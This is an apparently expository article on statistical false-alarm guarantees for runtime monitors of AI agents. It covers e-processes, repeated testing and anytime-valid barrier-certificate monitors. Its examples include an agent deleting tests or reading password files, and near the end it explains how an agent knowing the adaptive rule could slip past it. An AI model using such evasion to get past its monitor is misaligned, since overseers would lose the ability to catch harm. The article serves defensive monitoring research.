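# Statistical guarantees for the alarms of AI agent monitors

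## What a monitor's false-alarm rate measures

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task. It runs commands, edits files, opens web pages or sends messages, then reads the results and decides what to do next, often for dozens of steps with nobody watching. Some operators therefore run a second program, called a runtime monitor, that reads each step as it happens and raises an alarm when the record of the agent's steps looks wrong.

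A monitor is of little use if it misses bad behaviour or if it keeps interrupting good work. Every false alarm halts a job or takes up a reviewer's time, so an operator would like to know the false-alarm rate before switching the monitor on, and ideally to have a proof that it stays below some figure, say 5%. Statisticians developed such proofs for people who look at data as they come in and may stop at any moment, such as wartime testers of munitions and doctors running clinical trials. These proofs apply to agents only under certain conditions. A more basic problem is that "a 5% false-alarm rate" can describe either a monitor that interrupts 5% of an agent's jobs or one that interrupts nearly all of them.

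### A coding agent and its monitor

Suppose a software company has a coding agent that works through a queue of bug reports. For each report, the agent reads some files, edits the code, runs the test suite and submits a patch. Work on one report is a run, and each command the agent issues is a step. A typical run has 20 steps. The company worries that the agent might sometimes delete a failing test instead of fixing the code, or open a password file in the same folder. So after every step, a smaller model reads the command and its output and gives the step a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more suspicious steps. An alarm rule specifies when scores trigger an alarm. The simplest rule is a threshold, such as pausing the run and calling an engineer as soon as a score exceeds 0.8.

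Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, splits a monitor into the same two parts. Each completed interaction gets a score, and the alarm goes off the first time a statistic of the scores so far exceeds a fixed level. In the company's rule, the statistic is just the latest score. It could also be a running total, and the choice matters a good deal.

An alarm time of this sort is a stopping time. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) defines a stopping time as a rule under which one knows, at each moment, whether to stop or keep going. Pausing at the first score above 0.8 is such a rule, but pausing at the most suspicious step of the run is not, because nobody can tell which step that is until the run has ended.

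The null hypothesis is the statement of normal behaviour that the monitor collects evidence against. In this case, it is that the agent is fixing the bug in the ordinary way. To calculate anything, a statistician has to express this in numbers, for example as the hypothesis that the scores in this run follow the same distribution as the scores in past runs that engineers checked and found clean. A false alarm, or Type I error, is an alarm that occurs while the null hypothesis is true. A missed detection is a bad run that gets no alarm, such as one in which the agent deletes a test unnoticed. The detection rate, or power, is the share of bad runs that get an alarm.

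The translation into numbers can go wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose the company upgrades its test suite, and the new output format raises the scores. The scores no longer follow the old distribution, so the statistical null hypothesis is false and an alarm counts as correct. The engineer who responds to the alarm will find that the agent did nothing wrong and will reasonably call the alarm false.

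Nearly every guarantee also needs an assumption about how observations depend on one another. Two events are independent if knowing about one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. The steps of a run are rarely independent, since an agent that has just opened a strange file is more likely to do something strange next. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption, which holds if shuffling the order of the observations leaves their joint distribution unchanged. For example, names drawn from a hat without putting any back are exchangeable because every order is equally likely, but they aren't independent because a name that has been drawn can't be drawn again.

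Exchangeability alone is enough to bound the false-alarm rate. Suppose the company summarises each run by its highest score and has 99 clean runs on file. If the next clean run is exchangeable with those, it has at most a 1 in 100 chance of scoring above all of them. Setting the threshold at the highest score on file therefore gives a false-alarm rate of at most 1% for that next run, averaged over which runs happened to end up on file. The company doesn't need to know how the small model produces its scores. Labelled runs held out for setting the threshold are called a calibration set.

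The weak point is the assumption of exchangeability, which Xie considers difficult to justify for deployed language models because prompts arrive over time, users adapt to earlier responses, retrieved documents change, tools feed results back into later steps, and a model update may shift everything at once. The problem of transport is whether an error rate established on the calibration set still holds on deployment runs, and careful calibration alone cannot settle it.

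### Per step, per run, per task

Suppose the company finds that a clean step has a 5% chance of scoring above the threshold. If the steps are independent, a clean run of n steps has a 0.95^n chance of raising no alarms, so its chance of raising at least one is 1 − 0.95^n. That is 22.6% for a run of 5 steps, 40.1% for 10 and 64.2% for 20. The company's engineers would therefore be called to almost two in three clean 20-step runs, even though the false-alarm rate per step is only 5%.

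Steps are not independent, so 64.2% is only one possible answer. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), an audit of monitors that read an agent's internal activations, gives the range. If each alarm opportunity has a false-alarm rate of p and a unit contains n opportunities, the chance of at least one false alarm in the unit lies between p and the smaller of 1 and n × p. The low end occurs if, for example, 5% of the company's repositories contain odd file names that push every score over the threshold, while the other 95% never trigger an alarm. The false-alarm rate is then 5% per step and also 5% per run. The high end occurs if every clean run has exactly one command that sets off an alarm, equally likely to fall at any of its 20 steps. The rate per step is still 5%, but every run has a false alarm. For a company with 500 clean runs a day, a 5% per-step rate could therefore mean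 25 interrupted runs, 500, or the 321 that independence would give.

Even measured on a million steps, the per-step rate could not distinguish these two imaginary companies. Gao makes the same point about test data in general, that measuring more individual rows can't correct a mistake about the unit. The remedy is to count false alarms per run, because the run is the unit that costs money here.

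To keep the per-run rate at or below 5% over 20 steps without assuming anything about dependence, the company can set the per-step rate at 5%/20, or 0.25%. Assuming independence would permit only slightly more, 0.256%. But if the steps are strongly dependent and alarms cluster in the same runs, a per-step rate of 0.25% may mean a per-run rate not far above 0.25%. The company has then set its threshold much higher than it needed to and will miss bad runs that it could have caught.

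The per-run false-alarm rate also depends on run length. If the steps are independent, a threshold that gives a rate of 22.6% on 5-step runs gives 64.2% on 20-step runs, even if the monitor and the agent's behavior at each step stay the same. A company that calibrates on easy bug reports, which take few steps, and then gives the agent hard ones will see its per-run rate climb.

Even a run may be too small a unit. Many systems retry failed tasks, and if a request leads to ten attempts, the user experiences an alarm in any of them as an interruption of that one request. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in ten attempts is again 40.1%. For one of the audited benchmarks, Gao uses sets of ten attempts at the same task as the unit. Gao treats the result as a stress test for systems that retry, not as an estimate of the rate for a single execution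 or for a controller that halts at its first alarm and so never makes the later attempts. Units with retries are also harder to classify as good or bad, because the same request can contain both a false alarm on a harmless attempt and a correct detection of a harmful one.

Research papers on monitors usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which captures none of this. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad item scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. It doesn't describe performance at any particular threshold, and computing it over steps gives long runs more weight than short ones. An operator who has to choose a threshold and counts false alarms by run can learn little more from it than that the score carries information.

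### Checking the same data again and again

The alarm rule described so far uses one score at a time. Another rule keeps a running total of the scores, which could reveal a bad run where no single step looks terrible but the whole looks slightly off.

Suppose the company rescales its scores so that on clean runs they follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independently from step to step. After n steps, it divides the sum of the scores by the square root of n. On a clean run this ratio also has standard deviation 1, so it falls outside ±1.96 with a probability of 5%. If the company decides beforehand to check the ratio only once, after step 20, it has a valid test with a 5% false-alarm rate. A monitor instead computes the ratio after every step and raises an alarm the first time it goes beyond the limit.

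In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), Peter Armitage, C. K. McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated how repeated testing changes the error rate. Ludbrook (2003) reprints their figures for a nominal 5% test in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*. Those figures appear below, next to the rates for tests that share no data.

| Number of tests | Separate independent tests (1 − 0.95^n) | Running total rechecked, normal data | Running total rechecked, yes/no data |
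|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40.1% | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 37.4% | 22.7% |

Yes/no data, such as whether a command failed, produce fewer false alarms. No outcome of five or fewer fair coin flips is extreme enough to reach 5% significance on a two-sided test, so the early looks can't raise an alarm, and each later look has less than a 5% chance of raising a false one. The blog post *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (Statistics in Seattle, 2014) simulated 10,000 random sequences for each entry and came within a percentage point of these yes/no figures.

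The normal column grows much more slowly than the column for independent tests because consecutive looks share most of their data. For m larger than n, the correlation between the ratios after n and m steps is the square root of n/m. Between looks 99 and 100 it is 0.995, so the hundredth look adds almost no new chance of error. Between looks 10 and 100 it is 0.32, because most of the data at look 100 arrived after look 10, so the later test is close to an independent one.

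This is also why the false-alarm probability keeps rising as a run continues. Every tenfold increase in the data adds another nearly independent chance of a false alarm, and an unlimited run can have any number of such increases. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments that users can check at any time, gives a false-alarm probability of 100% for anyone who stops the first time an ordinary p-value falls below a fixed level and has no limit on the sample. It also considers users who wait until a sample-size calculator confirms that they have enough data for an effect of the size seen so far. At 10,000 observations, these users still have more than twice the nominal error rate.

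Statisticians have long complained about this. Ramdas and colleagues trace the complaint to William Feller, who in 1940 saw researchers on extrasensory perception sampling until they had a significant result, and to Francis Anscombe, who in 1954 gave the practice its best-known name, "sampling to a foregone conclusion". The formulas are correct, but as Armitage explains in *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting*, they apply to a single analysis, not to continuous analysis of accumulating data.

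When the number of looks has a limit, a stricter level at each look can keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. For ten looks at normal data, the nominal level at each look is 1.07%. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit McPherson with putting this correction into a table that doctors could use. For 20 looks the level is about 0.8%, which is less strict than the 0.25% the company would need if it knew nothing about the dependence between looks, because the calculation accounts for their overlap. But McPherson also insisted that a trial's protocol fix the number and timing of the looks beforehand. A company can do that if it caps every run at 20 steps. If its agent may finish after 12 steps or after 2,000, it can use the table only by setting a cap so high that early alarms become needlessly hard to trigger.

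### p-values and e-values

A p-value is a number computed from data such that, if the null hypothesis is true, it falls at or below any level u with probability at most u. For the usual test, it is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of data at least as extreme as the data observed. The definition covers one p-value, computed once, from a sample whose size did not depend on the results. A monitor that alarms at the first p-value below 0.05 will alarm whenever the smallest p-value in the whole sequence is below 0.05. Each p-value in the sequence may satisfy the definition even though the smallest does not, and the table above shows how far it falls short.

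An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1, and large values are evidence against that hypothesis. If an e-value reached 20 with a probability above 5% under the null hypothesis, those cases alone would contribute more than 20 × 0.05 = 1 to the expected value, and the remaining cases could not lower the total because the statistic is never negative. So an alarm that sounds when the e-value reaches 20 has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, and in general a threshold of 1/α gives a rate of at most α.

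Ramdas and colleagues explain e-values as the results of bets. For the coding agent, the null hypothesis is that the next command fails with a probability of at most 10%, whatever has happened in the run so far. A gambler who suspects a failure rate of 30% starts with one unit of money and stakes all of it at every step. A failed command multiplies the money by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and a successful one multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, about 0.78. If commands fail 10% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.7/0.9) = 1, and if they fail less often, it is below 1. Three failures in a row turn one unit into 27, which exceeds the limit of 20 and sets off the alarm.

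The gambler can watch the money after every step and quit at any moment without invalidating the evidence. On a clean run, the expected money after the next step, given everything so far, is never more than the money in hand now, so no rule for when to quit can make the game profitable on average. A running measure of evidence that is an e-value at every stopping time is called an e-process. By Ville's inequality, the chance that an e-process ever reaches 20 on a clean run is at most 5%, however long the run. This error bound is anytime-valid, meaning that it holds however often someone checks the data and whenever they stop. The steps need not be independent. The failure rate may vary with the history of the run, as long as it never goes above 10%, which is an assumption about the agent that could be false.

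The gambler has to carry the money forward from step to step. If the company instead computed a fresh e-value at each step and sounded the alarm at the first one above 20, the chance of a false alarm would compound as described earlier, from up to 5% at each step to up to 64.2% over 20 independent steps. P-values can also remain valid under continuous checking. One example is 1 divided by the highest value that an e-process has reached so far.

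Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, tested both approaches in a simulated comparison of two groups with no true difference and 100 looks at the data. Stopping at the first unadjusted p-value below 0.05 gave false positives in 37.6% of studies, very close to the 37.4% from 1969. Their e-value procedure gave 2.2%, well under the 5% limit, which suggests that it is more cautious than the limit requires. A method that lets a company look whenever it wants gets weaker evidence from the same data, so it raises alarms later or misses more problems. After three failures in three steps, for example, the gambler's 27 corresponds to an anytime-valid p-value of 1/27, or 0.037, while the ordinary p-value is 0.1 cubed, or 0.001. The ordinary p-value is valid only if the company had decided in advance to look exactly once, after step 3.

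### Two meanings of "calibrated"

People who build monitors often call them calibrated, which can describe either the score or the threshold. Forecasters call a score calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that a fifth of the runs that score 0.2 are bad. Testers call a threshold calibrated if it was chosen to keep the false-alarm rate below a stated limit, which is how the "calibration set" of 99 clean runs was used. Xie similarly distinguishes confidence, a property of a model's output, from validity, a property of the whole procedure under the conditions of its use.

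A score can be perfect in the forecaster's sense and leave the false-alarm rate far too high. Let the company's monitor give each of 1,000 finished runs a single score, with these results:

| Score | Runs | Bad runs | Good runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 700 | 7 | 693 |
| 0.20 | 300 | 60 | 240 |

Exactly 1% of the runs in the first row and 20% of those in the second are bad, so the forecasts match the frequencies perfectly. The company decides that a one-in-five chance of sabotage warrants review and sets the alarm threshold at 0.20. Of the 933 good runs, 240 trigger an alarm, a false-alarm rate of 25.7% per run. If the budget was 5%, the rate is about five times too high, and the only way to lower it is to raise the threshold above 0.20, which produces no alarms at all. An even less informative monitor would give every run the score 0.067, the overall share of bad runs. Its forecasts would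 also match the frequencies, but it couldn't distinguish any run from another.

A monitor can control false alarms even if its scores are not probabilities that a run is bad, because the false-alarm rate depends on which runs score above the threshold. Suppose a monitor's threshold holds false alarms to 5%, and then the threshold and all the scores are divided by ten. The same runs still set off alarms, so the false-alarm rate is unchanged, but nearly all runs that score 0.09 may now be bad.

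### What a guarantee may bound

Even when the unit and the meaning of "calibrated" are clear, a claim about false alarms can refer to several quantities. Patra and Jha treat error control under a fixed plan, anytime validity, control over many tests and calibrated prediction as separate guarantees, each with its own conditions on how the data were collected and checked. For monitors, five quantities recur. The last column gives their values for the coding agent in the simplest case, where each run has 20 clean steps and each step has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm.

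| Quantity | What it is | In the simplest case |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per step | The probability that a clean step gets an alarm | 5% |
| Any alarm in a run | The probability that a clean run gets at least one alarm | 64.2% |
| Any alarm ever | The probability that an endless clean stream gets at least one alarm | 100% |
| Average run length | The expected number of observations before the first false alarm when nothing has changed | 20 steps |
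| False discovery rate | The expected share of false alarms among all alarms raised | Unknown without the share of bad runs and the detection rate |

("Run" in "average run length" is an old quality-control term and doesn't refer to an agent's runs.) Bounding "any alarm ever" is the most demanding of these for a monitor that never switches off. A rule that gives every clean step the same independent chance of an alarm can't do it, however small that chance is, because the probability of at least one false alarm approaches 1 as the stream continues. The gambler's e-process can, because the gambler's money tends to shrink on a clean stream, making a false alarm less likely over time.

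## A test that needs no calibration data: monitoring a learned safety certificate

The gambler who bet against the coding agent needed a claimed failure rate to bet against, in that case at most 10%. A company would normally estimate that rate from past runs, which brings back the problem of transport. Engineers who build robots and other controlled machines sometimes have a better starting point, because their safety argument already contains a precise statement about what the machine should do next. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, use such a statement as the null hypothesis of a monitor. Their false-alarm bound holds for runs of any length and requires no labelled runs to set a threshold.

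### What a barrier certificate is

The state of a machine is the list of numbers that describe it at one moment, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. Some states are safe and the rest are unsafe. A barrier certificate is a function B that gives every state a number and meets three conditions. B is never negative, it is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and from any safe state its expected value after the next step is no higher than its value now. The monitor treats a run as over at the first unsafe state, so B's later values don't matter.

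One of the test systems is simple enough to check by hand. Its state is a single number x, and the states between −1 and 1 are safe. At each step, the system computes x(1 − x²) and multiplies it by a random factor drawn uniformly between −1 and 2 to get the next x. The certificate is B = x². Since the square of the random factor averages 1, the expected next value of B is x²(1 − x²)², which is never more than x². From x = 0.4, for example, B is 0.16 now and 0.113 on average after the next step. B can still go up, because a factor of 2 would take x to 0.672 and B to 0.45.

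A valid certificate gives a safety bound: the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value of B at the start. For a run that begins at x = 0.4 that is 16%. (The bound can be very loose. In this system no factor up to 2 can carry x beyond 0.77, so the true probability is zero.)

For a machine with dozens of state variables, engineers usually can't write down a suitable B, so they train a neural network to serve as one. The training procedure samples states, simulates what comes next and penalises the network when B rises, but it doesn't check the states it didn't sample. Cao and colleagues also draw only one next state for each sampled state, because a machine in operation can't repeat the same moment, and they concede that the resulting function is not necessarily a valid certificate. Even a valid certificate can stop being valid if the environment changes, as in their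 example of a drone in a warehouse whose floor plan has changed since the training.

If the machine were deterministic, a single observed rise in B would refute the certificate. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, monitor learned certificates in such systems by looking for violations directly. This doesn't work with random disturbances, because B can jump from 0.16 to 0.45 even when the certificate is valid. The monitor has to judge whether B rises more than chance can explain.

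### Betting against the certificate

The null hypothesis is that at every step, given everything that has happened in the run so far, the expected change in B is zero or negative. Let d be the actual change in B over one step. The monitor begins the run with money M = 1. Before each step it chooses a stake λ, which may be zero but not negative, and after the step it multiplies M by

E = 1 + λd.

M grows when B rises and shrinks when B falls. As in the gambler's game, the alarm goes off when M reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a tolerated false-alarm rate α of 5% per run.

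If B rises by 0.1 at every step and the stake stays at 2, each step multiplies M by 1.2. M is 18.5 after 16 steps and 22.2 after 17, so the alarm comes at step 17. If B instead alternates between rising and falling by 0.1, the factors are 1.2 and 0.8, so each pair of steps multiplies M by 0.96 and M shrinks over time.

The monitor must fix λ before it observes d. For example, if B rises or falls by 0.1 on the toss of a fair coin, the null hypothesis is true. But if the monitor chooses λ after observing d, using 2 for a rise and 0 for a fall, M never shrinks. Every run then produces a false alarm at the seventeenth rise, which comes at step 34 on average.

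With λ fixed in advance, the proof that M can't be expected to grow takes one line. At the moment of betting, M and λ are known numbers, so the expected value of M after the next step is

M × (1 + λ × expected d).

Under the null hypothesis the expected d is at most zero, and since neither λ nor M is negative, the expression is at most M. M is therefore a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value, given the past, never exceeds its present value. M is also nonnegative and starts at 1, so Ramdas and colleagues call it a test supermartingale. Its expected value after any fixed number of steps is at most 1. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas point out in *Estimating Means of Bounded Random Variables by Betting* (2020) that this argument does not depend on how the monitor picks its stakes.

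The gambler's 5% bound relied on Ville's inequality, which now has a short proof. Suppose the monitor stops betting the first time M reaches 20 and keeps its money. Staking zero from then on is a permitted strategy, so the expected value of its money after N steps is still at most 1. Let p be the probability that M reaches 20 within N steps. The monitor ends with at least 20 in those cases and at least 0 in all others, so the expected value is at least 20p. Since it is also at most 1, p is at most 1/20. This holds for every N, and the probability that M ever reaches 20 is the limit of these probabilities as N grows, so it is also at most 5%. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare events, gives the same proof in formal notation.

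The certificate's safety bound comes from the same inequality. B is a nonnegative supermartingale, so if it starts at 0.16, the probability that it ever reaches 1 is at most 0.16.

Ville's inequality is nearly exact when M lands close to its threshold. In the example, M was 22.2 at the alarm, above the threshold of 20. According to Ramdas and colleagues, this overshoot is the main reason the true false-alarm rate of a step-by-step test stays somewhat below the bound. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, hold that methods based on e-values and e-processes, which include this betting test, are the only admissible ones when data may be checked at any time. A method is admissible if no other valid method does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere.

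### How much to stake

The proofs require M to stay nonnegative, so λd must never fall below −1. Because B can't drop below zero, it can never fall by more than its current value. Cao and colleagues therefore cap the stake at 1/B. A stake of 2, as in the example, is within this cap only while B is at most 0.5. To keep that stake when B is higher, the engineers would have to know that B never falls by more than 0.5 in a single step.

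Within the cap, the stake λ is chosen to make M grow quickly if the certificate is wrong. The logarithm of M is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and for small stakes log(1 + λd) is roughly λd − λ²d²/2. The sum of this approximation over past steps is largest when λ equals the sum of the increments d divided by the sum of their squares. Cao and colleagues use this ratio, replace it with zero when it is negative, and never stake more than 100. At each step, they also shrink both sums by 8% before adding the new increment, so an increment loses half its weight in about eight steps.

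The forgetting matters because, without it, the increments sum to the current value of B minus its starting value. If B falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and then climbs back to 0.4, that sum stays negative throughout the climb, so the monitor stakes nothing during it. In the experiments with invalid certificates, monitors without forgetting raised far fewer alarms.

A simpler rule always stakes 1/B. The factor 1 + d/B is then the next value of B divided by the current one, so the product of these factors over the run is the current B divided by the starting B. This rule, which Cao and colleagues call direct monitoring, is just as valid and raises the alarm when B reaches 20 times its starting value. But if B ever falls to zero, M does too and stays there regardless of later evidence, a risk that Ramdas and colleagues call "betting the farm".

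Because of the cap, no permitted strategy earns more than the direct one while B rises steadily, so a run in which B climbs from 0.2 to 1 this way multiplies the money by at most 5. The machine has then become unsafe, but the monitor can't have sounded the alarm. A valid certificate with a starting value of 0.2 allows up to 20% of runs to end that way, and an event with a probability of 20% can't be evidence at the 5% level, so the betting rule isn't at fault. Adaptive stakes do better when B goes up and down. If B triples three times and falls back in between, direct monitoring ends with M = 3, while a monitor that staked nothing on the falls and staked fully on the climbs would have 27.

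### Valid and invalid certificates in simulation

Cao and colleagues tested both rules on simulated systems whose certificates they could prove valid or invalid. For each system they drew 1,000 starting states and simulated 1,000 runs of 400 steps from each, with α = 5%. The table gives the results for the constant threshold of 20. "Worst start" is the highest alarm rate for any starting state, and "starts above 5%" is the share of starting states where more than 5% of runs set off an alarm.

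| System | Certificate | Adaptive, worst start | Adaptive, starts above 5% | Direct, worst start | Direct, starts above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional system | Valid | 0.9% | 0% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Oscillator | Valid | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Oscillator, disturbed from step 100 | Invalid | 92.0% | 82.1% | 100% | 18.1% |
| Second oscillator, learned controller | Invalid | 96.3% | 79.0% | 69.4% | 24.0% |

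The false-alarm bound held at every starting state, even for direct monitoring, whose false-alarm rate came within a fraction of a percentage point of it. On the invalid certificates, direct monitoring worked very well from starting states where B was tiny, because B soon reached twenty times its starting value, and poorly elsewhere. The adaptive stakes detected the invalid certificates from a much wider range of starting states. Cao and colleagues also tried averaging several fixed betting rules, but this did no better than direct monitoring, mostly because fixed rules keep losing money while B is falling.

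The 82.1% and 79.0% count starting states, and a state counts in full even if only 6% of the runs from it set off an alarm, so they are not detection rates. The monitor raised an alarm in 47.3% of all runs on the disturbed oscillator and 46.7% on the second one, measured with a stricter threshold early in the run. It therefore missed a provably wrong certificate in about half the runs.

This is partly because the test is slow. On the second oscillator, the evidence took about 300 steps to reach the threshold, and runs of 100 steps produced no alarms. Small violations take a long time to prove in any test. For normal scores with a standard deviation of 1 whose mean shifts from zero to a known value m, *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) cites a 1974 result by Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund that their test needs about (2/m²) × ln(1/α) observations on average when m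 or α is small. At α = 5%, that is 24 observations for a shift of 0.5 and about 600 for a shift of 0.1. The first oscillator's disturbance was small. At the state where Cao and colleagues proved the certificate invalid, it raised the expected next value of B from at most 0.1986 to 0.2032.

An alarm also means something different in each of the two invalid cases. On the second oscillator, 42.9% of runs became unsafe, and stopping each run at its alarm reduced this to 22.7%, so more than half of the runs that would have become unsafe still did. The disturbed oscillator set off alarms in nearly half its runs, but none of its million runs left the safe set. Those alarms were correct, because the null hypothesis was false, but stopping the machine in response would not have prevented any unsafe runs.

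### A threshold that changes during the run

Many runs have a deadline, such as a time limit or the end of a fuel supply. Cao and colleagues use the deadline to vary the alarm threshold. With a deadline of K steps, the alarm goes off at step t if M reaches a^(K−t)/α, where the operator chooses the constant a. At the deadline, the threshold is 1/α for any a. Before that, it is higher if a is above 1 (a patient monitor) and lower if a is below 1 (an impatient one). In the simulations, the patient monitor's threshold fell from about 1,090 to 20 over 400 steps, while the impatient monitor's rose from about 7.4 to 20.

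Ville's inequality bounds the false-alarm rate for both kinds of threshold. A patient threshold never falls below 1/α, so it raises an alarm only when the constant threshold would have too, and the false-alarm rate stays at or below α. An impatient threshold is lowest at the first step, where it equals a^(K−1)/α, so the bound for the whole run is α/a^(K−1). In the simulations this bound was 13.6% instead of 5%. The worst starting state of the valid one-dimensional system had a false-alarm rate of 3.5% with adaptive stakes and 11.4% with direct stakes, which is most of the way from 5% to the 13.6% bound.

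A better-designed curve can't avoid this drawback. Cao and colleagues show why with an artificial game in which the money stays at 1 until a step where the threshold h is below 1/α. At that step, the money jumps to h with probability 1/h and otherwise falls to zero. The game is fair, but its false-alarm rate is 1/h, which is more than α. Any threshold that is fixed in advance and dips below 1/α at even one step can therefore exceed the 5% limit for some system that satisfies the null hypothesis.

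A patient threshold suppresses false alarms from brief disturbances, such as a drone's wobble after takeoff. But it can only remove or delay alarms, and leaving part of the 5% false-alarm allowance unused early in the run doesn't make the monitor more sensitive later.

### The robot arm

The most realistic test used π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. In a simulator, the arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. A run became unsafe when the arm left a box-shaped workspace. Cao and colleagues introduced six faults: they rotated the movement commands by one of three angles, combined one of those rotations with a dead zone in the motors, or pushed the hand with a constant force of 10 or 25 newtons. Each task had ten starting positions, which gave 180 runs with a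 fault and 30 without. Runs lasted up to 300 steps, or 15 seconds, and α was 10%. An alarm locked the arm's brakes.

Without the stop, the arm left the workspace in 83 of the 180 faulty runs (46.1%). The threshold strongly affected how many of those exits the monitor prevented.

| Threshold | From start to deadline | Bound on false alarms per run | Faulty runs with an alarm | Faulty runs that still became unsafe |
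|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 3.7 to 10 | 27% | 76.1% | 10.6% |
| Constant | 10 | 10% | 72.8% | 22.2% |
| Patient | 546 to 10 | 10% | 35.0% | 36.1% |

The impatient and constant thresholds raised nearly the same number of alarms, but the constant one let through twice as many exits because its alarms came too late. Some faults were too fast even for the impatient monitor. On the drawer task with the stronger push, and on the bowl task with the two larger rotations, the arm could leave the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, which is less than two seconds.

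Cao and colleagues chose the impatient threshold for their main result because they considered a missed exit serious. This choice weakens the guarantee against false alarms. With α at 10%, their theorem allows them in up to 27% of runs. None of the 30 fault-free runs set off an alarm under any of the thresholds. That is encouraging, but 30 runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would have a 21% chance of raising no alarm in 30 independent runs.

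The bound may not apply even to the fault-free arm. For each task the certificate was a neural network trained on 20 fault-free runs and 120 constructed unsafe states, and Cao and colleagues don't prove that it was valid even for the undamaged robot. If B tended to rise during normal work, the null hypothesis would be false, and alarms on healthy runs would correctly reject it. The method needs no calibration set for the threshold, but it still needs data to learn the certificate, and the false-alarm rate an operator experiences depends on how well the certificate was learned. The network also read 134 exact coordinates from the simulator, including the positions of all objects, which a real robot would have to estimate from its sensors.

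An alarm does not necessarily predict harm, as the runs with the weaker push show. None of those 30 runs left the workspace and 12 completed the task, yet 15 set off an alarm. With the brakes, only 10 completed it. Across all faults, at least 54 of the 137 alarms occurred in runs that would have stayed inside the workspace. Braking reduced the total number of completed tasks by only two, because few of the faulty runs were achieving anything. To get the robot working again, the researchers had to correct its commands using data from the monitored runs. It then completed 101 of the 180 tasks and left the workspace once. The monitor added only 0.43 milliseconds to each 50-millisecond step.

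Robot monitors that use a calibration set rest on a different assumption. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes one whose guarantee, like the one from the company's 99 clean runs, holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Its guarantee also covers only false alarms. Guaranteeing that a monitor will catch failures would require examples of failures or assumptions about what they look like, and the barrier monitor has neither.

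### Systems that adapt

Like the gambler's bound, the monitor's bound doesn't need independent steps, because its proof uses only the expected change in B at the next step, given everything so far. A robot may slow down after a near miss, repeat a movement that worked or drift into a part of the room it has never visited. The bound still holds as long as the expected change is at most zero from wherever the robot is. The robot could even read the monitor's current stake and money and respond to them. The expected gain would still be at most zero, because the monitor fixed the stake before the step and the null hypothesis covers every possible history.

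The guarantee then depends on whether the null hypothesis holds for every history. A barrier certificate makes a claim about each safe state separately, so a valid one holds even for an unusual sequence of states. Many null hypotheses only make a claim about an average. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a monitor for servers that might be leaking a language model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. The monitor learns what harmless responses look like from a period when the server is known to be clean, and its bound assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution. If the prompts shift, or a user chooses them based on earlier responses, the null hypothesis can be false even when nobody is stealing the weights.

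Detection has no comparable protection, although some betting rules guarantee a minimum wealth. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) gives a rule for scores between −1 and 1 whose wealth after n steps is at least exp(nm²/8)/n, where m is the average score. This holds for any sequence of scores, including one that an opponent chose to defeat the rule. If no alarm has sounded at a threshold of 20, the average must be closer to zero than 0.42 after 400 steps and 0.10 after 10,000. These limits restrict how far an opponent can push the average, but they are loose for short runs. The guarantee is useless for a barrier because the increments of B add up to its total change. A climb from 0 to 1 over 400 steps has an average increment of 0.0025, far below the 0.42 limit.

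Cao and colleagues give no such floor for their adaptive rule, and an agent that knew the rule could evade it. The monitor stakes nothing when recent increments add up to a negative number. If B drifts down for a while and then jumps from 0.1 to 1 in one step, the machine has become unsafe but M hasn't changed. The first step of every run can't change M either, because the monitor has no increments yet on which to base a stake.

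An agent can also do harm in ways that B doesn't measure. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) describes monitors that compare the observed steps with the probabilities in a full model of the system, again with a false-alarm bound for an entire run of unlimited length. These monitors can detect departures from the model that leave B unchanged, but somebody has to supply the model. Bets that compare two probability densities similarly need those densities, which usually have to come from data.

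The barrier monitor resets M to 1 at the start of each run, so the 5% bound applies to each run separately. False alarms accumulate over many runs unless the operator divides the 5% among the runs.

The software company could try the method on its coding agent if it found a suitable B, one that shouldn't be expected to rise while the agent is fixing a bug. The number of failing tests would probably be a poor choice. A legitimate fix may break twenty tests before they all pass again, and the monitor would count that as evidence against the agent. The number also falls when the agent deletes a failing test, so the monitor wouldn't count the deletion as evidence, even though this is the behavior the company is worried about.

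## Stopping an agent partway through a run: E-valuator and a single threshold

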